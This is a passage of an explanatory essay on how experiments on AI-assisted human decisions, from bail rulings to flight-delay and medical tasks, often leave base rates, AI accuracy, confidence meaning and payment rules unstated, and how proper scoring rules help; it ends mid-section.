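Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge is preferable when a false positive costs about as much as a false negative, or more. That is true for violent crime, but it overstates the results for missed court dates and new crimes, which are ambiguous at equal costs. Both results are also ambiguous among white and female arrestees. Someone who thinks a new crime is worse than unnecessary bail gets no answer from the overall result for new crimes. The analysis covers only about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial,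 and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method.

The judge's decision might differ from the formula's recommendation even when their risk estimates match. The preprint explains that the recommendation takes into account the jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, so the formula already includes assumptions about costs. A similar ambiguity affects a further test, in which the language model Llama 3 made the decisions and required unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge. Its prompt told it to require bail if the risks of misconduct were "too high", but didn't define "too high" or say how the two errors compared. The model may have predicted behaviour badly, or it may have required bail at a lower level of risk than the judge did.

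A single cost ratio also leaves out whether bail makes any difference. An earlier analysis of the trial separated people who would offend only if released from people who would offend whatever the judge decided. The 2025 framework counts requiring bail from someone in the second group as a correct decision, although it does not prevent the offence. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) varies the cost of an unnecessarily harsh decision and the cost of a bad outcome, and estimates the share of cases in which cash bail is best at each combination. *Triage Score* (2026) gives the judge four options, from release without payment to remand in custody, and lets the value of each decision depend partly on what would have happened under the others. These approaches can represent more of what people care about in a bail decision, but they require stronger assumptions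 about outcomes that nobody observes.

### Whose costs count

Readers of the bail study can choose the cost ratio that matches their own values, but court records don't reveal the judge's values.

This creates a problem for anyone who uses such records to look for bad decisions. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of committing a new crime, and one is the sole carer of a small child. A judge who thinks jailing the carer would do more harm may release her and jail the other defendant. A researcher who scores only new crimes will see identical risks and different decisions, and may conclude that the judge misread one defendant's risk. In a 2018 study comparing judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions, Kleinberg and colleagues called this omitted-payoff bias. The decision-maker appears to make mistakes because the researcher's score leaves out something the decision-maker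 values.

*Man and machine* (2026) describes how Kleinberg and colleagues limited the problem by studying a setting where judges were legally supposed to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Cases went at random to judges who differed in leniency, which let the researchers estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. In one of their simulations, following the algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Violent crime also fell, and racial disparities could fall at the same time, so a judge's special concern about either wouldn't account for the gain. But judges may still consider a defendant's family despite the legal instruction, and the simulation didn't include the harm to the family.

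Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks when researchers can detect systematic mistakes in records of this kind. An earlier version of the paper, Rambachan (2022), explains that this is difficult because researchers don't know what decision-makers want or everything that decision-makers know. One can therefore defend almost any single decision. For example, releasing someone with a 60% chance of offending is right if unnecessary detention is twice as bad as a new crime, because detention is then justified only when the chance of offending is above 67%.

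Researchers can learn more from patterns across many decisions. If a judge regularly releases one group of defendants at a 60% risk and jails another at a 30% risk, no single threshold can explain both choices. The judge may have misjudged the risks, detention may do more harm in the first group, or the judge may have seen something in court that the records omit. To call the pattern a mistake, a researcher has to rule out the last two explanations, which takes assumptions about the judge's values and information. Rambachan sets out assumptions that make it possible to identify systematic mistakes and derives a statistical test for them. Researchers can use the test without knowing the judge's exact error costs, but its conclusion is only as credible as those assumptions.

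An experiment avoids much of this trouble because the researcher can state the costs, but professionals may still apply the costs they use at work. A radiologist might recall patients for more tests whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 5%, which implies that she considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. If an AI marks a scan as clear in an experiment graded by accuracy, and the chance of cancer is 20%, she will recall the patient and the researcher will record underreliance. Her choice is still right by her clinic's standards, and she may have complete confidence in the AI, because a 20% chance of cancer is well above her threshold for a recall.

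If the instructions had clearly given both errors the same cost, her choice would be a mistake in the experiment, but it wouldn't show that she would use the AI badly at work. The stated costs are the right standard for judging whether people can pursue a given goal with an AI's help. A claim about clinical practice needs the costs that apply in the clinic, and patients, doctors and hospitals may disagree about those.

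One way to learn a professional's error costs is to show her cases with known probabilities and find the probability *t* at which her choice changes. The implied cost ratio is then (1 − *t*)/*t*. This method assumes she takes the probabilities at face value. A doctor who switches at 25% may consider a missed case three times as bad as a false alarm, or she may weigh the errors equally and treat a stated 25% as if it were 50%. Her choices alone can't distinguish these explanations.

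Researchers who can't settle on one set of costs can report the range of costs over which their conclusion holds, as the bail study did. For the scan with a 20% chance of cancer, recalling the patient is right for anyone who considers a missed cancer more than four times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

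## What participants must know: base rates, AI accuracy and confidence

Under the flight payoffs, a traveller should refuse a flight once the chance of a delay passes 36%. To apply that threshold, she has to estimate that chance for the flight on her screen. Researchers often tell participants how accurate the AI is, but she can't work out the chance of a delay from that alone.

### One warning, two base rates

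Suppose an AI correctly predicts 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. The meaning of its warnings depends on how many flights run late. These are the counts per 100 flights at two base rates:

| | 10% of flights late | 50% of flights late |
|---|---|---|
| Late flights with a warning | 8 | 40 |
| Punctual flights with a warning | 18 | 10 |
| Chance of a delay after a warning | 8/26 = 31% | 40/50 = 80% |
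| Best action under the flight payoffs | book | do not book |

The AI is equally accurate in both columns, but the traveller should ignore its warning in the first and follow it in the second. Late flights are four times as likely as on-time ones to get a warning, so a warning multiplies the odds of a delay by four. After a warning, refusing is the better choice only if more than about 12% of flights run late. A participant who doesn't know the base rate can only guess whether to follow this AI's warnings, and researchers who record underreliance when she books despite one are scoring that guess.

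Overall accuracy, without separate figures for late and punctual flights, is even less useful. If 20% of flights run late, a program that predicts "no delay" every time is 80% accurate, but its predictions contain no information.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) repeats a well-known example in which a mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of women without cancer. If 1% of the women have breast cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. When asked for this probability, physicians have often given the 80% detection rate. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect because it gives too little weight to the base rate, here the 1% of women who have cancer. Before researchers can diagnose it in an experiment, they have to make sure that participants know the base rate.

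### What a confidence score means

Many AI systems show a confidence score with each prediction. The scores are calibrated if, for example, predictions with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time. But scores can be calibrated over all predictions without being calibrated for each label.

Suppose the AI makes predictions with 80% confidence for 100 flights. It predicts "no delay" for 80 of them and is right on 72. It predicts "delay" for the other 20 and is right on 8. It is right on 80 of the 100 flights, so its confidence score is calibrated overall. But the chance of a delay is 40% after a "delay" prediction and 10% after a "no delay" prediction. A participant who takes the score at face value will think these chances are 80% and 20%.

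Under the flight payoffs, this misunderstanding doesn't change her decisions, because both pairs of figures fall on the same sides of the 36% threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, she will wrongly refuse flights with a "delay" prediction. If booking a late flight is five times as bad as missing a punctual one, the threshold drops to about 17%, and she will wrongly refuse flights with a "no delay" prediction.

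Hullman and colleagues raise a related objection to their own hypothetical flight experiment. Its display shows the probability that the model is correct given the flight's features. They argue that participants can't derive the chance of a delay from this probability because it isn't conditional on the model's prediction. They recommend showing the probability that the model is correct given both the features and its prediction, and describing it that way in the instructions.

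Taken literally, the objection doesn't apply to an ordinary classifier. It always makes the same prediction for the same features, so the two probabilities are identical. If the model predicts "delay" for every flight with exactly these features and is right 80% of the time, the chance of a delay for such a flight is 80%.

The objection does apply if the prediction can vary while the features stay the same. An appendix to *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) derives how many predictions should be right among cases with the same calibrated score. For 100 cases with an 80% chance of a positive outcome, its formulas give 80 positive predictions, 64 of them right, and 20 negative predictions, 4 of them right. These counts fit a model that predicts a positive outcome at random, with probability equal to the score. Such a model is right in 68% of these cases, but only 20% of the time when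 it predicts a negative outcome. Showing "68% confident" beside a negative prediction would badly mislead the participant.

The objection also applies to pooled scores, which are much more common. Researchers rarely have many flights with the same features, so they check calibration by grouping flights with the same score. These groups can contain both "delay" and "no delay" predictions, as in the example of 72 and 8 right answers. Hullman and colleagues define calibration this way, so their recommendation is sound for the scores a real experiment would display.

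Vague wording adds to the problem, because a participant who reads "the model's confidence in its prediction" can't know which of these probabilities the researchers mean. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) argues more generally that people have to use a confidence score in the sense its designer intended. The simplest remedy is to display the chance of a delay and check that this number is calibrated. Because there are only two outcomes, the chance of no delay is then calibrated too.

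### Ways to supply the information

Researchers can tell participants the base rate and the AI's accuracy for each outcome. If the prediction is the only signal, this is enough to calculate the posterior, but participants have to do the calculation themselves. Counts such as "8 of 26 warnings" make this easier than percentages do. Hullman and colleagues also suggest showing animations of how often each outcome occurs and asking participants to report the base rate back, so that researchers can check whether they absorbed it.

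Another option is to show participants a sample of past cases with their outcomes. They can learn from it without formulas, but small samples are unreliable. In the earlier example of 100 flights, where the chance of a delay after a warning was 40%, suppose participants see 20 past flights, six of them with warnings. In about 54% of such samples, at most two of the six flights will have been late, and a participant who takes the sample at face value should ignore the warnings. Even a sample with 60 warnings would mislead participants about a quarter of the time. Researchers can avoid this by choosing examples in the same proportions as the trials and telling participants so.

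If the display gives the posterior directly, participants don't need the base rate, and Hullman and colleagues warn that stating it might confuse them. The displayed probability has to be accurate for the trials in the experiment. Participants only have to compare that probability with a threshold, so the experiment can't show how well they combine an AI's prediction with a base rate.

Finally, researchers can reveal the outcome after each trial and let participants learn the probabilities. One trial teaches very little, so this takes many trials. The standard for a rational decision also changes, because a rational participant knows more on trial 50 than on trial 5. Researchers who grade every trial against the full data-generating model will blame participants for mistakes they couldn't yet have avoided.

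People may also learn less from feedback than a rational agent would. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) gave participants a simple problem and told them both the base rate and the reliability of the signal. Most neglected the base rate at first. A 2020 version of the paper reports that learning was slow and partial over 200 rounds of feedback. Esponda and colleagues found that mistakes tend to persist when people have the wrong mental model, because it makes them confident in their first answers and less attentive to feedback. They could fairly call these answers mistakes because participants had the necessary information. An experiment with 20 trials and no stated base rate couldn't support the same conclusion.

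### When the stated accuracy is wrong for the trials

Some studies give participants enough information, but it doesn't match the trials. In the most common case Hullman and colleagues found, researchers told participants the model's held-out accuracy (its accuracy on cases set aside for testing) and then showed them trials on which its accuracy was different.

Suppose a participant would get 70% of cases right on her own and reads that the AI gets 80% right. If she can't tell which of its predictions are wrong, she should follow all of them. But the researchers have chosen trials on which the AI is right only 60% of the time. Following it lowers her accuracy by ten percentage points, and the researchers report overreliance, although she made the best choice given what she knew.

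The researchers could grade her against the stated 80% instead, since the normative decision depends on the information she was given. That works only if she learns nothing during the trials. If she sees the outcomes, she has to weigh the instructions against her own experience, and the researchers haven't given her any basis for deciding how much to trust each.

Such mismatches can arise from the way researchers choose trials. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), the AI was right on 75% of the trials, less often than on the test data, because the researchers used stratified sampling. They drew set numbers of cases from different groups. If researchers draw equally from each level of confidence, the AI's overall accuracy changes, but predictions with a calibrated score of 80% are still right 80% of the time. If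 they select cases by whether the AI was right, the scores become misleading too. With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, those shown with 80% confidence would be right 50% of the time.

### An experiment with an unbalanced model

Von Felten and colleagues selected their trials by whether the AI was right. They recruited 46 people in the UK to judge whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, from ten symptoms that don't clearly separate the three. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's diagnosis. They completed 60 trials with each of two models, in random order, for £8.50 and a £0.50 accuracy bonus that everyone received regardless of performance.

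The researchers had trained one model on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on a set that was about 90% dengue cases (class imbalance). The balanced model was right on 81.9% of test cases and the unbalanced one on 73.2%. From each model's predictions, the researchers randomly drew 30 right and 30 wrong ones, so both models were right on exactly half of the trials. Participants therefore saw the same accuracy from both models, so any difference in reliance would come from the kinds of errors each model made.

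| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice (RAIR) | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Right first answers kept despite wrong advice (RSR) | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Advice from the balanced model lowered the odds of diagnosing dengue rather than a cold by 21%, while advice from the unbalanced model raised them by about 58%. With the unbalanced model, participants' first answers also shifted towards dengue over the trials. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that class imbalance makes it harder for people to rely on AI appropriately and reinforces their neglect of base rates.

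The experiment supports the claim that the two models changed people's behaviour differently. Whether the behaviour was inappropriate is less clear, because the instructions and the trials implied different base rates. The instructions described the common cold as the most prevalent human disease and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. But in the balanced condition, diseases were evenly distributed, so roughly a third of the patients had dengue.

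A participant who believed the base rates in the instructions would almost never diagnose dengue from symptoms that all three diseases share. She would reject a correct dengue diagnosis from the AI, which would lower her RAIR. The unbalanced model diagnosed dengue especially often, so some of the drop in RAIR may come from participants sensibly applying the base rates they had read. The study also treats choosing the three diseases equally often as a sign of base-rate neglect, although the diseases were equally common in the balanced condition.

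### What participants already know

Researchers may leave out the base rate because they expect people to know roughly how often flights run late. Suppose a participant believes from experience that 10% do, but half of the flights in the experiment are late. If the AI is 80% accurate for both late and on-time flights, then given her beliefs she should ignore its warnings, and the researchers will record underreliance. Someone who wrongly believes that half of all flights run late will score better.

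As a remedy, Hullman and colleagues propose collecting each participant's own answer before showing the AI's, which makes this knowledge part of the decision problem. Researchers can then estimate from the data how often each combination of human and AI answers occurs with each outcome. Guo and colleagues use such estimates to work out whose answer a rational agent would choose.

A first answer doesn't tell participants how accurate the AI is, though. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (short for data-generating process), by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), 377 US residents looked at 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, they estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommend "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate. About half of the participants were also told the AI's overall accuracy and how often it gave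 each recommendation for people over and under 21. Nobody was told that half of the photographs showed people over 21, but each participant's first estimate can serve as the prior for that photograph.

Even for participants who received the AI's error rates, researchers can use Bayes' rule to find the correct revised estimate only if the AI's errors are unrelated to what the participant noticed in the photograph. If a beard makes both the participant and the AI overestimate someone's age, the AI's agreement is weaker evidence than its error rates suggest. Kovach and colleagues show that without an assumption of this kind, Bayes' rule allows almost any revision of an estimate between 0% and 100%.

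It still implies that someone who is completely certain should never change their mind. Participants instead made their largest revisions when the AI contradicted estimates close to 0% or 100%, whether or not they had the information about accuracy. This is not clearly an error, because a person who moves a slider to 100% may only mean that they are very sure.

### When the person and the AI share evidence

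How strongly human and AI errors are correlated can matter more than how often either is wrong. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. If their errors are independent, two flags raise it to 83.1%.

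Suppose the error rates stay the same, but the same kinds of harmless marks on scans confuse both the doctor and the AI, so the AI also flags half of the healthy patients whom the doctor wrongly flags. The chance of disease after two flags is then only about 9%. A participant who knows only the base rate and both error rates therefore can't tell whether to treat a patient with two flags.

Researchers can tell participants how often the AI is right when it agrees with them and when it disagrees. They can also adjust the AI's confidence scores. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) argues that ordinary calibration may not be enough, because the scores should also fit the participant's confidence in her own prediction. Calibrating the scores separately at each level of her confidence is enough to achieve this. An AI score of 80% then means 80% both for cases she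 finds obvious and for cases she finds hard, and she can use it without knowing how her errors and the AI's are related.

People who treat overlapping evidence as independent count the shared part twice, which economists call correlation neglect. The Bayesian framework models this for a person estimating a number. It measures the quality of evidence by its precision, the inverse of its variance, and writes λ for the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If she neglects the overlap, her expected squared error is

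$$\frac{T + 2\lambda a}{T^2}$$

where *a* is the precision of the AI's evidence, and *T* adds together the precisions of the prior, her own evidence and the AI's. When λ is below one half, the AI's advice helps her even though she combines it badly. Above one half, advice from a weak AI makes her worse.

For example, suppose a participant treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own, when two thirds of it overlaps with hers. The prior and her own evidence each have a precision of 1, and the AI's evidence has a precision of 0.5. Her expected error is 0.500 alone and 0.507 with the advice, but allowing for the overlap would reduce it to 0.483. The advice helps her only if the AI's precision is above about 0.67. To call her mistake correlation neglect, a researcher would have to show that she had some way of knowing how much the evidence overlapped.

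*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to choices between two answers and fits it to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with the language models GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. The AI's help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave its evidence only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would. Kong and colleagues estimate that better-calibrated trust would add about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. They couldn't estimate precisely how well people allowed for overlap, because the data contained little of it.

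They call the low weight undertrust, but their model assumes that the AI's message conveys exactly how strong its evidence is. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has to guess that strength, and might reasonably discount the answer because they have no track record to judge it by. Under the model, this caution would also count as undertrust.

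## What published studies leave unstated

Two reviews indicate roughly how often experiments give participants the information they need. One checked whether participants could have worked out the best answer, and the other collected what researchers wrote about payment.

### An audit of 46 experiments

Hullman and colleagues checked published studies against their own criterion, which is whether a rational agent could have found the best answer from what participants were given. They drew 46 studies at random from a survey by Lai and colleagues of experiments on AI-assisted decisions. The survey covers ACM (computing) and ACL (computational linguistics) conferences from 2018 to 2021, although the sample also includes three older papers.

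Hullman and Kale coded the studies, recording whether each task had a true answer to score against, whether the researchers drew conclusions about flawed decisions, and whether participants had enough information. They also recorded whether the researchers graded answers by the same rule they used to set payment, and whether they paid everyone the same amount regardless of their answers.

Seven studies had no answer to score against, because they dealt with matters such as perceived fairness or opinions of recommended music. Hullman and Kale judged that all of the other 39 drew conclusions about flawed decisions. The remaining codes for those 39 were:

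| | Yes | In part | No | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants could have found the best answer | 7 | 3 | 25 | 4 |
| Same rule for paying and grading | 7 | 1 | 25 | 6 |
| Flat payment | 14 | 1 | 16 | 7 |

The last row adds up to 38 because the payment question didn't apply to one study. Only four studies have a "yes" in both of the first two rows. One of them also has a "yes" for flat payment, which looks like a coding error, because a flat payment gives every answer the same score and researchers don't grade answers that way.

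The three studies marked "in part" for information gave participants enough information in some conditions but not in others. This undermines the comparison between conditions. If only the group that sees explanations also learns how accurate the AI is, even a rational agent might decide better in that group, and the improvement would be wrongly attributed to the explanations.

The audit's broad conclusion is probably right, but its exact figures deserve some caution. Hullman and colleagues say that "at best" more than 70% of the studies denied participants the chance to do well, a figure that counts the four unclear studies as failures. If all four had passed, the share would be 64%.

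The coders also wrote the criterion. They divided the studies between them and discussed only the difficult ones, so many codes rest on one person's reading. Some of those readings changed between the draft and the published version, both of which started from a sample of 46 papers. In the draft, which Jessica Hullman (2024) described in *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, 11 papers were excluded as unsuitable and 6 of the remaining 35 passed. In the published version, 7 were excluded and 10 of the remaining 39 passed, counting partial cases.

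Hullman and Kale coded the studies from papers and their supplements, and some papers said little about what participants saw. They marked a study as unclear when they noticed such a gap, but a paper can also omit an instruction without any sign that it existed. Some of the 25 failures may therefore reflect incomplete reporting rather than what participants were told. Readers can't tell which failures these are either, so the studies' conclusions remain hard to assess.

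The claim that all 39 studies found fault with people's decisions is weaker than it sounds, because the coding guide counts any study that ranks conditions by how well participants did. A randomized experiment can support such a ranking even when the decision problem is underspecified, and some of the 39 may have claimed little more than that. The audit also doesn't estimate how many conclusions would have changed if the researchers had fully specified the decision problem, and for cases far from the decision threshold, none might have.

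### Paid by one rule, graded by another

The second row of the table covers a problem that can arise even when participants know everything they need. If researchers pay participants by one rule and grade their answers by another, the same answer can be good under one rule and poor under the other.

Suppose participants see 100 flights, each with an accurate chance of delay and an AI prediction that names the likelier outcome. They lose 30 cents for booking a flight that runs late and 10 cents for refusing one that leaves on time. The chance of delay is 10% for 40 of the flights, 35% for another 40, and 80% for the last 20. With these costs, a participant should refuse any flight with more than a 25% chance of delay. She therefore refuses the 40 flights in the middle group, although the AI predicts that each will be on time. On average, she does as follows:

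| | Maximizes her payment | Follows every prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Late flights booked | 4 | 18 |
| Punctual flights refused | 30 | 4 |
| Money lost | $4.20 | $5.80 |
| Accuracy | 66% | 78% |

She did what the researchers paid her to do and earned $1.60 more as a result. If they grade by accuracy, though, they will see that she did 12 points worse than the AI and rejected 26 correct predictions, and they will probably report underreliance or a bias towards caution. Grading by accuracy judges her refusals against a 50% threshold, although she made them at a 25% threshold.

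Flat payment creates a different mismatch. Participants earn the same whatever they answer, so the payment gives them no reason to prefer one answer over another, and the researchers have to assume that they were trying to be accurate. According to the study-by-study codes, 13 of the 25 studies with mismatched rules paid a flat amount. Another ten paid by performance but graded by a different rule from the one that set the pay, and the codes don't establish how the remaining two paid.

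It is debatable whether the 13 belong in the count. The coding guide treats the flat payment as the scoring rule even when the instructions ask participants to do their best, on the grounds that a rational agent responds to the money. But Hullman and colleagues' recommendations allow researchers to state a scoring rule without attaching money to it. By that standard, a study that paid a flat amount but clearly told participants that each correct answer scores a point, and each wrong one nothing, used one rule throughout. This seems more sensible, since many people try to do what they have agreed to do. An instruction to "do your best" does not state a scoring rule, because it leaves participants to decide how bad each mistake is.

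Hullman and colleagues recommend that researchers analyze results with the rule used to pay participants and explain any departure from it. They make an exception for studies that ask for probabilities and pay for them with a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest reports. Researchers can later apply different penalties for errors to those probabilities.

They also noticed that researchers rarely compared participants' scores with the best achievable score. In several papers, researchers paid participants for performance under one rule but reported results as plain accuracy, as if 100% were possible. In the flight example, even someone who reasoned perfectly and cared only about accuracy would be right on 78 flights.

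### What 97 papers report about payment

In *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju reviewed experiments in which crowd workers made decisions with an AI's help. They screened a list of 81 papers that covered the literature to 2021, added papers from six conference series up to November 2023, and kept 97. From each paper they extracted the passages on payment and motivation, then sorted them into themes. Several papers appear in both reviews, so the two aren't independent evidence.

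Of the 97 papers, 83 mention a base payment, 52 mention a bonus, and eight don't mention incentives. Kaur and colleagues also report that 47 papers mention both and 41 mention only a base payment, but if the totals of 83 and 47 are right, the 41 should be 36. Researchers seldom explained how they had chosen the amounts.

The bonuses vary a good deal. Among the schemes that Kaur and colleagues quote are:

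- five cents for each review labelled correctly;
- $5 for an overall accuracy above 65%, on top of $1 for taking part;
- five cents gained for a correct final prediction and two cents lost for a wrong one;
- 50 cents for a forecast within five percentiles of a student's actual rank, falling by ten cents for each further five percentiles of error;
- $1 if the participant's prediction was correct on one task chosen at random;
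- large bonuses for the two annotators who made the most virtual money.

A paper that mentions "a performance bonus" without giving the formula leaves out part of the decision problem, because a participant can have good reason to answer the same case differently under different payment schemes. For example, someone competing for one of two large prizes may do well to take risks that would only lower her earnings if she were paid five cents per correct answer.

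The number of papers with a bonus is a poor guide to how many participants knew what counted as a good decision. Some bonuses, such as 25 cents for completing a survey, had nothing to do with decisions. Participants can also know the scoring rule without a bonus if the instructions describe a score that has no cash value.

Only five papers discuss how the researchers told participants about the incentives. In one, the researchers explained the payment in a tutorial and included a question about it in a comprehension test. In another, they told participants that at least the top half would receive $2 for thorough evaluations, and then paid the bonus to everyone. The promise matters more than the payout for interpreting the answers, because participants acted on the promise.

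Five of the 97 papers discuss communicating payoffs to participants, but Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that other studies may have done so without reporting it. Researchers who write that participants could earn five cents for each correct answer very likely told them so. Still, their papers don't give the wording or any sign that participants understood it.

Twelve papers discuss whether the incentives affected their results, some only as a possible limitation. Among those that varied the payment, one found that rewards affected overreliance, and another found that the amount at stake made no difference to people's trust in a model over the small range it tested. These studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't support a general conclusion.

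More recent evidence suggests that payment can change the result of a reliance study. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could earn money for accuracy asked for AI advice less often. Payment also made their answers more accurate when AI advice was available, but had no effect on accuracy when it wasn't. If a paper on a similar experiment didn't mention the payment, it would omit something that can affect how much people rely on the AI.

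### Some experiments from 2025 and 2026

Both reviews stop before 2024, and practice may have improved since. The literature covered here includes no comparable audit of later work. The newest review of reliance experiments, by Raees and Papangelis, sorts studies by measures, interventions, subject areas, participants and type of AI, but payment, base rates and scoring rules are not among its main dimensions of analysis. Individual experiments show what has and hasn't changed, but there are too few to establish a trend.

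*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to meeting the criterion. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, and then saw a summary of its error rate. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, knowing that a success would earn them $0.50. A price drawn at random decided whether each bid was high enough, and participants completed a short tutorial on this process before bidding.

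Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool succeeded as often as it had in the demonstration, a participant who cared only about average earnings would bid 45, 35 or 25 cents. The lower bids don't necessarily show underreliance. Participants now had to write the prompts themselves, and they might reasonably doubt they could do this as well as the person in the demonstration. They had also seen only ten examples, and a cautious person might bid less than the average payoff. Anthis and colleagues conclude that seeing more errors made people use the tool less, which random assignment supports without any assumption about the right bid.

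*When Thinking Pays Off* states its payments precisely, and they differed between groups. The 180 participants identified objects in 30 distorted images by accepting the AI's answer or solving the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 pence if they solved the image themselves. A third also earned 3 pence for a correct answer, plus 6 pence for solving an image on which the AI's confidence was low.

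These payments change when a person should accept the AI's answer. In the second group, leaving effort aside, solving the image pays better for anyone who is more than half as accurate as the AI. A participant who is right half the time should turn down an AI that is right 90% of the time, because she expects 3 pence from solving the image and 2.7 pence from accepting the answer. The researchers describe these participants as gaming the scheme by putting the reward ahead of performance, but the participants were following the scoring rule they had been given, and the researchers judged them by a different one. The experiment is a fair test of which payment produces the most accurate team, but it can't show that one group judged the AI better than another.

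It is less clear what participants knew about the AI's accuracy. They saw its confidence as one of four labels, from "very low" to "very high", which don't correspond to probabilities unless the instructions define them that way. The researchers also chose the images partly by whether the AI was right, so even well-calibrated confidence scores could misrepresent its accuracy in the trials.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) illustrates a problem with setting stakes through a story. Participants made medical decisions with an AI's recommendations, and the researchers raised the stakes through performance pay and the description of the disease. In the low-stakes condition, the disease was mild and the treatment carried little risk, while in the raised-stakes condition, the disease was life-threatening and the treatment invasive. A deadlier disease makes it worse to miss a case, but a more invasive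 treatment makes it worse to treat a healthy patient. Participants who took the story seriously had to weigh these harms, and may have raised, lowered or kept their threshold for treatment.

The researchers graded both conditions by RAIR and RSR, the shares of correct switches to the AI and correct refusals to switch. These measures give a missed case and a false alarm the same weight. A change in either measure could therefore mean that participants thought harder because more was at stake, or that they adjusted to different penalties for errors.

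Flat payment hasn't disappeared either, as the used-car experiment from 2026 shows.

### Reporting the missing parts

Kaur and colleagues propose a procedure for designing payments, which they call the Incentive-Tuning Framework. It has five steps:

1. Identify the purpose of the incentives and the behaviour they should encourage.
2. Set a fair base payment, using minimum wages, platform recommendations, earlier studies or a pilot.
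3. Decide whether to offer a bonus and, if so, its size, its type, the measure of performance, and the formula that turns performance into money.
4. Ask participants afterwards whether the payment seemed fair and whether it motivated them.
5. Consider how the design may have affected the results.

Researchers can use a template to report incentives in the methods section of a paper. They fill in the purpose of the incentives, the hourly rate, the average and median amounts participants received, and the reasons for the base payment. For a bonus, they give the maximum, the performance measure and the payment formula. A public repository collects incentive schemes from earlier papers so that researchers can compare them.

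Kaur and colleagues try the framework on two published studies, with mixed results from the point of view of a decision problem. In one, participants judged how harmful a system's mistakes in detecting hate speech would be, and the researchers deliberately didn't pay for correct answers. Kaur and colleagues suggest a bonus for passing comprehension checks, which might get participants to read the instructions but would still give them no reason to prefer one judgment to another.

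The other study was about planning trips and paid £0.20 for each accurate answer. Kaur and colleagues considered paying more for correct answers when the AI was wrong, to discourage blind reliance. They decided against it because the bonus would influence the reliance they wanted to measure. It would also have changed which choices were best. If there are two possible answers and a correct one pays double when the AI is wrong, participants should reject the AI's advice unless it has at least a two-thirds chance of being right.

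The framework treats payment mainly as a way to motivate people, whereas Hullman and colleagues focus on how a scoring rule defines a good decision. The template reflects this difference. It has a field for the payment formula, so a carefully completed template would reveal the error costs. But it has no field for the base rate, the AI's accuracy on the trials, the rule researchers used to grade answers, or what participants were told about the payment formula. Researchers could complete every field and still leave readers unable to work out when a participant should have followed the AI.

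Publishing the instructions would fill much of this gap. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers share all study materials, including instructions, grading rubrics and AI prompts. If researchers followed this guideline, auditors would mark far fewer studies "unclear" and could check a "no" against the screens that participants saw. But publication wouldn't improve the instructions, and readers would have to reconstruct the decision problem from them.

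A paper can also say what participants did and didn't know. In their experiment on guessing ages from photographs, Kovach and colleagues told participants that honest reports would give them the best chance of a $6 bonus. They withheld the bonus formula until the end, when participants could choose to read it. They explain this decision, so readers have what they need to judge it.

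## Proper scoring rules and what they repair

A participant who refuses a flight shows only that she thinks a delay is likely enough to justify refusing. If researchers pay her under one set of penalties for errors and grade her under another, her refusal may not show whether her belief would justify refusing under the second set. They can instead ask her for the probability of a delay. A report of 35% means the same thing under any penalties, but only if she believes it, so researchers need a payment rule under which she expects to earn the most by reporting honestly.

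### Rewarding an honest report

Let θ be 1 if the flight is late and 0 if it is on time. Write *p* for the participant's belief that it will be late and *r* for the probability she reports. A scoring rule *S*(*r*, θ) is *proper* if reporting *r* = *p* maximizes her expected score whatever her belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) define the terms this way in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, where higher scores are better. Many other works treat scores as penalties, so lower scores are better.

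The Brier or quadratic rule, which dates from 1950 and came out of weather forecasting, subtracts the squared error from one:

$$S(r, \theta) = 1 - (\theta - r)^2$$

The participant expects a late flight with probability *p*, so her expected score is

$$p\,[1 - (1-r)^2] + (1-p)\,[1 - r^2]$$

The slope of this expression in *r* is

$$2p(1-r) - 2(1-p)r = 2(p - r)$$

The slope is positive when her report is below her belief and negative when it is above. She gains by moving her report towards *p* from either side, so *r* = *p* is the only best report and the rule is strictly proper. Any other report lowers her expected score by (*p* − *r*)². If she believes that the chance is 70%, she earns 0.79 on average by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%.

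Subtracting the absolute error looks just as reasonable:

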